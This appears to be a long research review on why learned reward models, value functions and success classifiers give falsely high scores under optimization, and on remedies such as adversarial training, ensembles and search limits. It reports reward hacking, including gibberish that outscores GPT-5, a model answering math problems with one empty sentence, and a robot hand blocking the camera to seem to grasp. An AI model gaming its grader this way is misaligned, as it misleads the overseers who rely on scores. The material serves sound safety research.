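In the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a commenter objected that people still need a way to get the benefits of planning. Turner replied that planning itself wasn't the problem, and later sketched a planner that values diamonds. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes at a time, accepts one if it increases the predicted number of diamonds, and stops when it finds no more improvements.

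Critics responded that this planner is also searching for a high score. The same applies to two well-known reinforcement learning agents: DreamerV3, which trains its policy on futures predicted by a world model, and TD-MPC2, which uses such predictions to choose actions. According to *TRAP* (2026), both base their behavior on comparing the scores of predicted futures. If so, a value function acts as a grader whenever a planner uses it to choose between plans, even if its designers don't call it one.

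Turner answers that the proposals would differ. An agent with a history of making diamonds would tend to suggest better ways of making them, while one with a history of getting high grades would suggest ways of influencing the grader. A similar point applies to images. If someone generates 10,000 pictures with a network trained to draw faces and keeps the five that a face detector rates highest, those five will probably be faces. Changing the pixels directly to raise the detector's score is much more likely to produce something that isn't a face.

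This is a good reason to expect a limited search to be safer, but it means the distinction depends more on how the agent was trained and how widely it searches than on whether it has values or a grader. Choosing one picture in 10,000 is equivalent to halving the options about 13 times. A more capable planner might search much further, or invent plans unlike any it encountered in training.

The experiments by Tian and colleagues support parts of both positions. Their planners had no separate objective of fooling the world model, but in more than half of the combinations they tested, a long enough search was sufficient to often replace good plans with bad ones. In the wall task, stopping at the best round raised the success rate from 39% to 56%. Correcting the training data raised it to 82% with the full search, so limiting the search recovered less than half of the lost performance.

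### Whose concept of a diamond?

The argument for an agent that values diamonds depends on the agent having roughly the right concept of a diamond. If its concept also covers an imitation that is easier to produce, making the imitation isn't a mistake by the agent's own standards. No part of the agent has to fool another, even though its designers would think it had exploited an error.

Defenders of Turner's view point out that an agent trained to make diamonds would investigate diamond mines and laboratories, which wouldn't produce the imitation by accident. Critics answer that if the imitation is much easier to make, a capable planner will eventually discover this and, given its values, will have no reason to reject the idea. The two sides disagree about how hard the spurious route is to find, but both can agree that the imitation would be easy to produce once the agent had thought of it.

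Critics also argue that giving an agent the right values requires accurate judgments during training. If people reward plans that only appear to produce diamonds, the agent may learn to value appearances. A reliable grader would then still be needed, but at an earlier stage. This objection is serious, but the requirement is less demanding in training, where a grader has to judge only the behavior that occurs. A grader whose score the agent tries to maximize has to withstand the best deception the agent can devise.

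### Can an agent check its own evaluation?

An agent might avoid spurious routes by checking whether it has misjudged a plan. Turner expects an agent that values diamonds to do this because being fooled would result in fewer diamonds. Critics say an agent with a grader could do the same if the grader gave low scores to plans that would mislead the grader.

Either kind of agent needs evidence that its evaluation is wrong. Tian and colleagues tested whether the world model's own predictions could distinguish successful plans from plans that had stopped working. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the predicted distance to the goal scored 0.51 in the wall task and 0.55 in the cube task. Several measures of how unusual the predicted future looked scored at most 0.63. The search had already selected plans whose predicted futures looked successful, so examining those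 futures again added little.

A different check worked much better. The researchers trained a small network to infer the total action needed to get from one state to the next. The planner then penalized plans whose actions didn't match the changes they were supposed to cause. This penalty raised the success rate in the wall task from 39% to 76%, even though the planner was optimizing a score that included it.

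Doubling the number of search rounds reduced the success rate with the check from 76% to 65% in the wall task, but made little difference in the other two tasks. The results show that an agent can detect some of its errors by comparing parts of its prediction that the original score ignored. However, the researchers designed the check, so the results don't show that an agent would think of one.

The same approach could help a vault planner detect interference, but not an exact collision at that layer. To detect a collision, the planner would need to examine an earlier layer or get new evidence, for example by weighing the stone.

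## Experiments that optimize against learned rewards and goal features

Developers often train a language model or a robot to raise a score that another network calculates. For language models, this network is usually a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. Its last step is a readout like the one for "diamond present". Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes it as

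r = w · h + b,

where h is the final activation vector, w is a fixed direction and b is a constant. The score therefore works much like a goal feature. Researchers can run an optimizer against it and check whether the outputs improve as the score rises. In several experiments from 2026, the score rose while the outputs stayed wrong or became meaningless. Most of these experiments recorded only inputs, outputs and scores, so they provide much better evidence that false high scores exist than evidence of what causes them.

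### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that a reward model would score highly. Before scoring, a fixed substitution replaced each response's tokens with others, turning ordinary sentences into strings of unrelated word fragments. One version of the substitution read one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary, and the other randomly shuffled a single vocabulary. The language model received only the reward model's scores, not its weights or activations.

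The researchers attacked two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. For each of 100 prompts, they scored eight responses and compared them with an answer from GPT-5. The table gives the average scores and the percentage of responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The two models' scores aren't on the same scale.

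| Text | Llama: average score | Llama: beat GPT-5 | Qwen: average score | Qwen: beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Trained, other model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The trained model's response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" among fragments of text in several languages. This response scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

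The random tokens are an important control. They scored far below GPT-5's answers, so the reward model doesn't simply give high scores to any text sufficiently unlike its training data. The substitution didn't raise the scores by itself either. With the shuffled vocabulary, responses averaged −18.15 before training, and only about 1% of them beat GPT-5's. The high scores appeared only after a search, much as near collisions between photographs did, so someone who tested the reward model only on random strings would have concluded that it handles gibberish well.

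The search could improve gradually because slightly better gibberish earned a slightly higher reward. The researchers also switched off the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, so the search may have found more than ordinary training would.

The substitution also made it nearly impossible to earn a high score with a sensible answer, because that answer would have come out scrambled. The experiment therefore shows that an optimizer guided only by scores can find a spurious way to raise them. It doesn't show that gibberish is easier to find than a good answer when both are available.

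The gibberish can't have collided exactly with GPT-5's answers, because it would then have received the same scores. Interference could explain the higher scores, since a well-chosen set of unrelated features can raise a readout further than the real feature normally does. A learned correlate could also explain them. If the reward model learned to favor a pattern common in good answers, a text might score higher by containing far more of that pattern than any good answer would.

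Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of response length by cutting the responses from the first attack on the Llama model at intervals of 256 tokens and scoring each shortened version. Up to 1,792 tokens, the average score stayed below GPT-5's. Adding the final 256 tokens raised it from about 7 to more than 30. If each fragment had added a little to the score, the average should have climbed more steadily. They suggest that the effect depends on length, but shortening a response also removes its ending. Whatever raised the score may be in the last part, which they could have checked by scoring that part alone. They didn't examine any activations, so the cause remains unknown.

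### More pressure on models that grade reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models, two from Skywork and one from Qwen, under increasing optimization pressure.

Before running any search, the researchers edited solutions and questions and measured how the scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed. Rewording a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1, as it should. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer matched it, lowered the average score by 0.85 for the Qwen model and 0.45 for the larger Skywork model. But inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered the Skywork score by only 0.15, and deleting the question entirely lowered the Qwen score by only 0.07. The models therefore penalized some flaws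 only slightly, even in fairly ordinary text.

In the second test, the researchers used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They fitted the tokens to eight solutions, then added them to eight solutions to new problems. For the smaller Skywork model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the average score on the new problems rose from 0.305 to 0.924. Many of the tokens were formatting or connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen model's fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

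The Qwen model may have appeared resistant because the researchers gave each solution the score of its worst step, so improving one step wasn't enough. But the search also lowered the score on the eight solutions it was fitted to, from 0.658 to 0.437. Because the search failed to raise even that score, its result is little evidence about whether high-scoring inputs exist.

In the third test, the researchers trained a small language model on AIME problems by reinforcement learning, with the process reward model's score as its only reward. With the Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps, while the share of correct answers fell to zero. The trained model had learned to respond to every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

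The token search had to leave the flawed solution in place, whereas reinforcement learning could replace it with a sentence containing no mathematics, so the third test gave the optimizer more freedom as well as more pressure. The Qwen model had been trained to find the first error in a solution, and it was right that the sentence contained none. This result could have happened without any feature misfiring. The score tracked a property that had merely accompanied the one people wanted, as happened with the agents that learned to go right in CoinRun.

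Training against the smaller Skywork model raised the score from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the solutions were elaborate and the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 after the rewording, so the wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

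Tiwari and colleagues attribute the rest to content, but accuracy is so low that the rest can hardly reflect much better reasoning. The simplest explanation for both parts is that the process reward model learned a correlate, favoring text that looks like careful mathematics. The test doesn't exclude interference, though, because rewording would also disrupt a delicate combination of interfering features.

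The language model in this test had only 1.5 billion parameters and solved almost none of the problems at any point in training. It may have been unable to solve them, which would have made the spurious route its only way to raise its score. A stronger model might have raised its score partly by solving more problems.

### Tracing false scores to features

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, looked inside two process reward models to find out which features produce falsely high scores. One was the Qwen model that Tiwari and colleagues later attacked. In one of their examples, a step required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, yet the step scored 0.973.

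The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and labeled the reasoning steps that were wrong but had high scores. They then looked for features whose activations differed between these steps and the rest. To remove the influence of those features, they recalculated each score with a range of typical feature values and averaged the results. Scores for the labeled steps fell by about 0.04 on average, while scores for normal steps changed little. Editing randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

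This is direct evidence that particular features contribute to false high scores. Choosing solutions by the adjusted scores also raised average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 57.3% to 60.2%. But a reduction of 0.04 leaves most of a score like 0.973 unexplained.

Song and colleagues interpret the features as habits of style or phrasing that annotators tended to reward, which would make them learned correlates. They didn't test whether interference could explain the activations instead. Suppose one feature normally fires when a step checks its own result. If it fires on a wrong step that contains a check, the feature is accurate, but the reward model gives it too much weight. If it fires on a step without a check, the feature is misfiring, possibly because of interference. Comparing average activations can't distinguish these two cases.

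In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the features more clearly, but these features belong to a different network. They compared a language model's responses before and after reward training, then trained a new network to reproduce the reward that would explain the change. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with those of the original reward models. They then trained an SAE on the new network's last activations and selected features that added unusually large amounts to the scores of known bad responses.

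A test involving overlong answers found 22 such features. Eight responded to wordy elaboration, six to repetition, five to unnecessary caveats and three to lists used as padding. In a test involving excessive caution, 19 features responded to stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. The combined contribution of the selected features separated bad responses from others better than the original reward did.

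These features look like learned correlates. A repetition feature that fires on a repetitive answer is firing correctly, and the mistake is in rewarding it. However, the SAE only shows how the reconstructed network arrives at its scores. The original reward model could arrive at similar scores through different features and could have interference that the reconstruction lacks.

The final readout shows why the two causes are hard to separate. If an SAE describes the activation vector as a sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, with activations f₁, f₂ and so on, then

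r ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + a constant.

This has the same form as the formula for interference, so a positive overlap with the reward direction may come from a preference the model learned from people or from a side effect of superposition, and the overlap alone isn't enough to tell which.

The size of the overlap between a reward direction and a concept direction can hint at whether crowding caused it. Nadaf measured this overlap for six concepts in an older Skywork reward model with 4,096 dimensions. It was 0.34 for agreement, 0.32 for verbosity, 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, so crowding alone probably doesn't explain these values. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, yet strengthening either one raised the score, so the measured directions may share a component for something more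 general, such as good writing. In ArmoRM, a second reward model, no overlap for these concepts exceeded 0.08.

Nadaf also found that adding up contributions at the end of a network doesn't show which parts caused the score. Nadaf measured how much each component added along the reward direction, and also how much the score changed when a component's activations were swapped between a good answer and a bad one. In one comparison, the final layer made the largest direct contribution, 5.60, but swapping a component in the first layer had the largest effect, 30.31. Across 64 components, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM. These results come from only three pairs of answers per model, so the exact correlations mean little, but the mismatch is a reason not to assume that a component with a large contribution caused the score.

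Other researchers use SAEs to make reward models easier to inspect. *SAFER* (2025) identifies safety-related features in an existing reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the SAE into the reward model, so each score comes from a small number of readable features.

None of these analyses shows that interference caused a false high score, so the link is an inference from the toy models and image classifiers. A direct test could start with the gibberish responses. Researchers would need to find a feature that fires on them even though what it represents is absent, show that unrelated active features overlap with it, and remove those overlaps to see whether the score falls. Nadaf's library includes tools for dividing a reward among SAE features, but Nadaf hadn't yet run this test.

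### Robots that only appear to succeed

Robots can raise a learned score only through physical actions, but some have still raised it without doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the best-known example, from a 2017 experiment by Christiano, Leike and colleagues on learning rewards from human judgments. People judged from a single camera view whether a robot hand was holding an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

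The judges made the mistake before any network learned from their answers, because from the camera's viewpoint a claw in front of an object looked much like a claw around it. This resembles a near collision between activation vectors, but here the two similar things were camera images, and the case is closer to the photograph taped over the vault's lens. A better reward network trained on the same judgments would have learned the same mistake.

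Later systems often replaced the judges with a success classifier, a network that estimates from an image the probability that the robot has finished its task. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, so a state wrongly given a 99% probability of success earns almost the highest possible reward. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a robot can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data, which the classifier can then mislabel as successes. How often this happens depends strongly on which failures the training data include. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, describes such states as "adversarial". Both works treat them as a practical problem and don't identify an internal cause.

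Newer systems use large models that process both images and language, and these also make mistakes without any search. According to *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. The robots succeeded at least 50% of the time on seven tasks when GPT-5 estimated progress, and on five when Gemini 3 Pro did. When training failed, these two models usually gave high progress estimates anyway. With the researchers' own model, which they trained to follow changes through a video, the robots reached that success rate on 24 tasks. Failures with this model more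 often came from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from.

They found three recurring errors. The judges missed brief events, misread objects that were only partly in view, and gave moderate scores to scenes that merely resembled success, such as a gripper lined up with its target. The second error is again partly due to what the camera shows. The third looks like a response to a learned correlate of success, and another of their experiments supports this. When they trained their model only on videos of experts, it gave inflated scores to near misses much more often. In those videos, being close to the goal almost always leads to reaching it, so training on them does little to teach a network to distinguish the two.

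### When success and failure rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images and a written instruction whether a robot has succeeded. Training raised the success rate from 17% to about 27%, but it also raised the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer from 14% to 25%. Rewarding actual success instead raised the success rate by 14 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by less than 2.

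The result also held on a physical robot. In 120 trials for each reward, robots trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24% of the time, compared with 10% for robots trained on actual success and 8% for the robot before this training.

Robometer had looked reliable beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Most failures in the first comparison were easy to recognize because the attempts achieved little.

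A standard result about reward training explains why both outcomes became more common. Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the initial behavior. In the best solution,

new probability of an attempt ∝ initial probability × e^(reward/β).

If optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common when its average reward exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. Successes averaged a reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts together, so both replaced attempts that achieved little. If every attempt received the average reward for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to about 30% under the formula and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 23%, close to the observed changes.

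The optimizer therefore took a spurious route that scored slightly lower than the real one. That route only had to score better than the robot's usual behavior, and the untrained robot already opened the wrong drawer fairly often. Comparing real and spurious activation thus requires considering the starting behavior as well as the reward. Under stronger optimization, the highest-scoring attempts matter most. In one set of experiments, where training concentrated on a few high-scoring behaviors, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and the success rate fell.

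The researchers also predicted the outcome of a second task before training. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The robot chose between the cubes mainly by position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. When the decoy was in that position, training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the share fell from 18% to zero. The same reward model and training method thus had opposite effects depending on the layout and the decoys.

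Luo and colleagues didn't examine Robometer's activations, but they tested which part of the image raised the score. After each attempt, they returned the objects not named in the instruction to their original positions in the simulator, rendered new images and scored those. The average score for wrong-drawer failures dropped to 0.19, below the average for all attempts, and training on the new scores hardly increased these failures. The wrong drawer's movement had evidently been raising the score.

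In another test, they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, but Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. This counts against an exact collision, because Robometer could distinguish the two kinds of attempt to some extent, but its scores didn't reflect which drawer the instruction named. The score most likely tracks a learned correlate, something like "a drawer has been opened".

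### Changing a goal feature inside an agent

Mini and colleagues did the reverse in their study of a maze-solving network. They looked inside the agent but didn't search for misleading inputs. In one experiment, they planted an artificial activation at a spot without cheese. In another, they replaced the activations of the 11 cheese-tracking channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, then checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the upper right corner divide.

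Across 200 mazes, the agent's behavior changed 40% of the time, but only 11% of the time when the copied activations came from a maze with cheese in the same place. The difference shows that the agent responds to the cheese's location in these channels, even when the activations come from an ordinary scene rather than an unusually high value set by hand. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

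The copied channels are a partial collision because only 11 of the layer's 128 channels match those for a different maze. The researchers created this match themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether any maze without cheese would produce it.

A false cheese signal also wouldn't control the agent everywhere. In about 5,000 mazes, the researchers tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or to the corner where cheese had been during training. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the dividing square, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to nearby cheese, so a false signal would probably work best near the agent's path. Researchers could test whether an optimizer can produce such a signal by searching over wall positions in mazes without cheese and checking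 whether any layout activates the 11 channels.

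## Ways to reduce spurious activation and their costs

Designers can make a goal feature less prone to spurious activation by changing the network that contains it, retraining that network on inputs that have falsely triggered the feature (adversarial training), combining the network with others, or limiting the search. Each remedy addresses only some causes of spurious activation. Adversarial training can also cause a different error, in which the feature keeps firing after the thing it represents is gone.

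### Reducing the overlap between features

Features interfere only when their directions overlap, so wider layers should reduce interference. In the linear model, S is the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with the others, and the break-even point is S = 1. A layer with 400 features and 100 dimensions would need to grow to at least 200 dimensions to bring the average S down to 1. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights.

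Extra width reduces interference only if the network uses the added dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with activation vectors of 384 numbers and found that 95% of the variation in them lay along 29 independent directions with light weight decay, but along 6 with the heaviest. As weight decay increased over this range, the correlation between attacks and class overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Lighter weight decay might therefore reduce interference with less computation than extra width would require, although developers use weight decay because it often improves accuracy on new data.

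Protecting only the goal feature takes much less capacity than protecting every feature. If one of 400 features in 100 dimensions had a dimension to itself, the highest possible average capacity of the other 399 would fall only from 0.25 to 0.248. Stevinson and colleagues showed that training can keep one class perpendicular to the rest. But the designers must know in advance which feature will serve as the goal, and the protection covers only one layer. A false signal from an earlier layer, or a learned correlate such as the blue cushion, would still activate the feature.

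Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to make all the features in one layer of a language model nearly perpendicular. They started with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that had 65,536 feature directions and trained it to minimize

reconstruction error + λ × (the sum of squared overlaps between directions),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step. They then froze the directions, inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and trained the model to work with it. Everything the model passed on at that layer had to go through the SAE, which allowed only 20 features to be active at a time.

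The penalty reduced the overlaps and did not significantly change accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. To test whether they could change one feature without disturbing others, the researchers found 12 features for men's first names and swapped one for another while the model solved problems about men. Across 3,960 swaps, the solution contained the new name 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one. The model solved about as many problems in both cases.

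Other measures gave weaker results. After a swap, the rest of the solution changed slightly less with the strongest penalty than with no penalty, but it changed more with the two weaker penalties. These problems are also an easy test of whether reasoning survives an edit, because a person's name has no effect on the arithmetic.

Miller and colleagues ask whether the method would also make a model more robust to attack. They did not test this, but their theory gives some reason to expect it. For a linear model, they prove an upper limit on the output error after an edit of size δ, and the part of the limit due to the edit is proportional to δ² times the average S. However, S can be large even when the directions are nearly perpendicular, if there are enough of them. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, so the average S for 65,536 directions is at least 27. The typical overlap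 could still be as small as 0.02, which would hardly disturb a single edit. But an optimizer that can change every feature could raise the goal feature about five times as much by changing the other features as by changing it directly. The limit of 20 active features may offer more protection than the penalty.

### Adversarial training can make a network ignore real changes

Adversarial training targets whatever errors PGD finds, so it doesn't require knowing why a network fails. It takes much more computation than ordinary training because every step includes an attack, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that accuracy falls because a network that has to reduce superposition to become robust can't represent as many features.

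A less obvious cost is that the network may stop responding to changes that matter. PGD training penalizes a network for changing its label when the correct label stays the same, but not for keeping its label when the correct one changes. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same label is useless, even though no perturbation can change its output.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give a more realistic example using MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most small changes to an image then have no effect, which makes the classifier robust to small attacks. But the same step can make an image that looks like a 1 collide with one that looks like a 4, because both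 can turn into the same black-and-white image.

The same thing can happen without an explicit threshold if adversarial training allows changes that are too large. Suppose the diamond covers 20 pixels of the vault's camera image. Removing it is a small change by most measures of distance, perhaps smaller than the noise the network has learned to ignore. Training the network to keep its "diamond present" feature on despite any change of that size would train it to keep the feature on after a theft.

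To test this on trained networks, Jacobsen and colleagues altered digits so that people would read them differently. For each digit, they found the most similar training image of another digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and copied over only the differences that seemed to matter. This changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. They showed the results to 40 people, and in 55 of 100 cases at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit. The researchers then checked how often various networks gave the same new answer as people.

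In this first study, an ordinary network agreed with people on 54% of the successfully altered digits. Three robust networks agreed less often (27%, 38% and 47%), but two agreed slightly more often (56% and 58%). *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reported the same figures for the robust networks but 80% for an ordinary ResNet-18, higher than all five. The paper also reported that, among networks that differed only in the allowed distance, those trained with a larger distance resisted PGD better but agreed with people less often on the altered digits. This is better evidence of a trade-off, because the five robust networks involved several quite different defenses.

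A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't prevent the problem. One network was proven to give the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was correct, but it also covered altered images that no longer showed the original digit. On 100 digits altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only about 60% of the time. On 50 digits that a researcher altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

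These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding by Engstrom and colleagues that adversarial training made near collisions harder to find, because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, the two studies measured different things. Engstrom and colleagues tried to match a whole activation vector with no limit on the image, while the digit experiments looked only at the final answer after a limited change. An adversarially trained network may therefore have fewer collisions between whole vectors while its decisions are less sensitive to small but important changes. A goal feature is closer to the digit experiments, since an optimizer only has to keep one readout high.

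Varying the training images in ways that don't affect the label can help. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often. But when the allowed distance was large, these networks still did worse than a network with no defense. For the vault, the allowed distance would have to be smaller than the change caused by removing the diamond, so the training would not address larger attacks.

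### Retraining a reward model on its failures

Developers can also let an optimizer exploit a reward model, collect the bad outputs that scored well, and retrain the reward model to score them lower. This can work whatever the cause, because retraining changes both the features and how the network uses them. In the poisoning experiments, for example, training on a correctly labeled image undid its collision. However, it is hard to find enough failures without asking people to check every output.

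Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement between two reward models to find them. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores above average and a second one scores very low. For such a response, the language model's own reward is

R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is greater than 1. The researchers kept responses on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, paired about 1,000 of them with ordinary responses labeled as better, and trained a new reward model with these pairs added to the original data. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process.

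The attacks worked on large published reward models. Human judges agreed in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, that the higher-scoring response was worse. One model rewarded answers that just repeated the prompt, another rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third rewarded text without punctuation.

A language model trained against the retrained reward model stayed better than its starting version for two to three times as many steps as one trained against a conventional reward model. In a simulated setting, where a larger reward model provided the true score, the peak score improved only slightly, and the main benefit was a smaller decline afterward. The full process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

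After two rounds, the attack stopped working and further rounds brought little gain. The reward model may still have had failures that the attack didn't find. Bukharin and colleagues note that the method can miss responses that both reward models wrongly score highly. It also starts from a language model's ordinary writing, so it may miss the kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found by scrambling the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues propose training on their gibberish but have not tried it.

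Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested how well protection against one attack carries over to others. In one attack, they took a response that people had rejected and edited it for up to 512 steps, stopping once a reward model scored it above the preferred response. In another, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and counted any rise in the score as a success. The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained on a combination of random edits, token swaps chosen with gradients, inserted sentences and PGD on token embeddings. Failed attacks count as 512 steps in the averages.

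| Attack | Success rate, ordinary training | Success rate, combined training | Average steps, ordinary training | Average steps, combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random typos and word changes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Token swaps chosen with gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% | – | – |

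The combined training made most attacks take longer but prevented only some of them. It included no examples of the swaps suggested by a language model, and that attack still nearly always succeeded. PGD training alone lowered the success rate of the gradient-guided swaps only from 95.3% to 92.7%. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from an average of 63.3% to 62.9% on two preference tests.

Tamber and colleagues also got somewhat better results when they used the robust reward models to train language models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, these models' responses beat those of models trained with the ordinary reward model about 46% of the time and lost 39% to 43% of the time. The models also changed less from their original behavior. The modest gain suggests that the ordinary reward model's flaws had not yet done much damage after this amount of training.

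### When several reward models help

Averaging the scores of an ensemble of several reward models protects against errors that only some of them make. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds.

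The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the outputs that optimization favored. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often, including when they were wrong, which made ensembles of them less useful. In one summarization test, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

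The linear model shows why the members need different features. Suppose K networks each have the same S for the goal feature, and the correlation between their overlaps is ρ. The optimizer now has to raise the average readout. Averaging K quantities with correlation ρ multiplies their variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/K, so if the overlaps average about zero, the ensemble has

S for the ensemble = S × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

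With five networks whose overlaps are unrelated, S falls from 3 to 0.6, and raising the real feature becomes easier than using interference. If the networks have identical overlaps, S stays at 3 however many there are. In their larger toy networks, Stevinson and colleagues measured correlations of 0.17 for independent classes and 0.80 for classes in a circle. At those correlations, five networks would reduce S from 3 to about 1.0 for independent classes, but only to 2.5 for classes in a circle.

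Ensembles that use fewer resources often share more features among their members. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two such designs, one that adds several linear readouts to a single network and one that gives each member its own small set of extra weights. It cites a comparison in which the second design was better at preventing language models from exploiting the reward. One would expect this, because averaging two readouts of the same vector, w₁ · h and w₂ · h, gives another readout, ½(w₁ + w₂) · h. If two inputs collide at h, every readout gives them the same score, whereas the extra weights in the second design can at least change the features.

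Separate networks can still share errors if they learn the same correlates from the same data. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human preference data, but in about half of a language model's responses after it was trained against the ensemble. Training for better summaries doubled their length, while training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers. Averaging didn't help because all the members rewarded these changes. These errors seem to come from learned correlates rather than shared overlaps, but they limit an ensemble in the same way.

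Designers could lower the score when the members disagree. Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between disagreement and quality for the responses their attacker wrote, but only −0.05 for ordinary responses. The penalty would therefore help with extreme failures but mostly add noise to the scores of normal outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that subtracting a measure of disagreement rarely did better than taking the average.

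### Limiting the search

The remaining remedies leave the feature unchanged and make the optimizer less likely to reach the feature's errors, usually by penalizing departures from the starting model's behavior. This penalty weights each output's initial probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so an output that was initially extremely unlikely needs an extremely high reward to become common.

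The penalty should work well against the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found after switching it off. If a starting model gave each of 2,048 gibberish tokens a probability of 1 in 1,000, the whole string would have a probability of 10⁻⁶¹⁴⁴. The gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by about 26 points, which would multiply its probability relative to those answers by about 10⁵⁷¹ with β = 0.02. The string would remain practically impossible, but the penalty could fail if enough other strings scored as highly.

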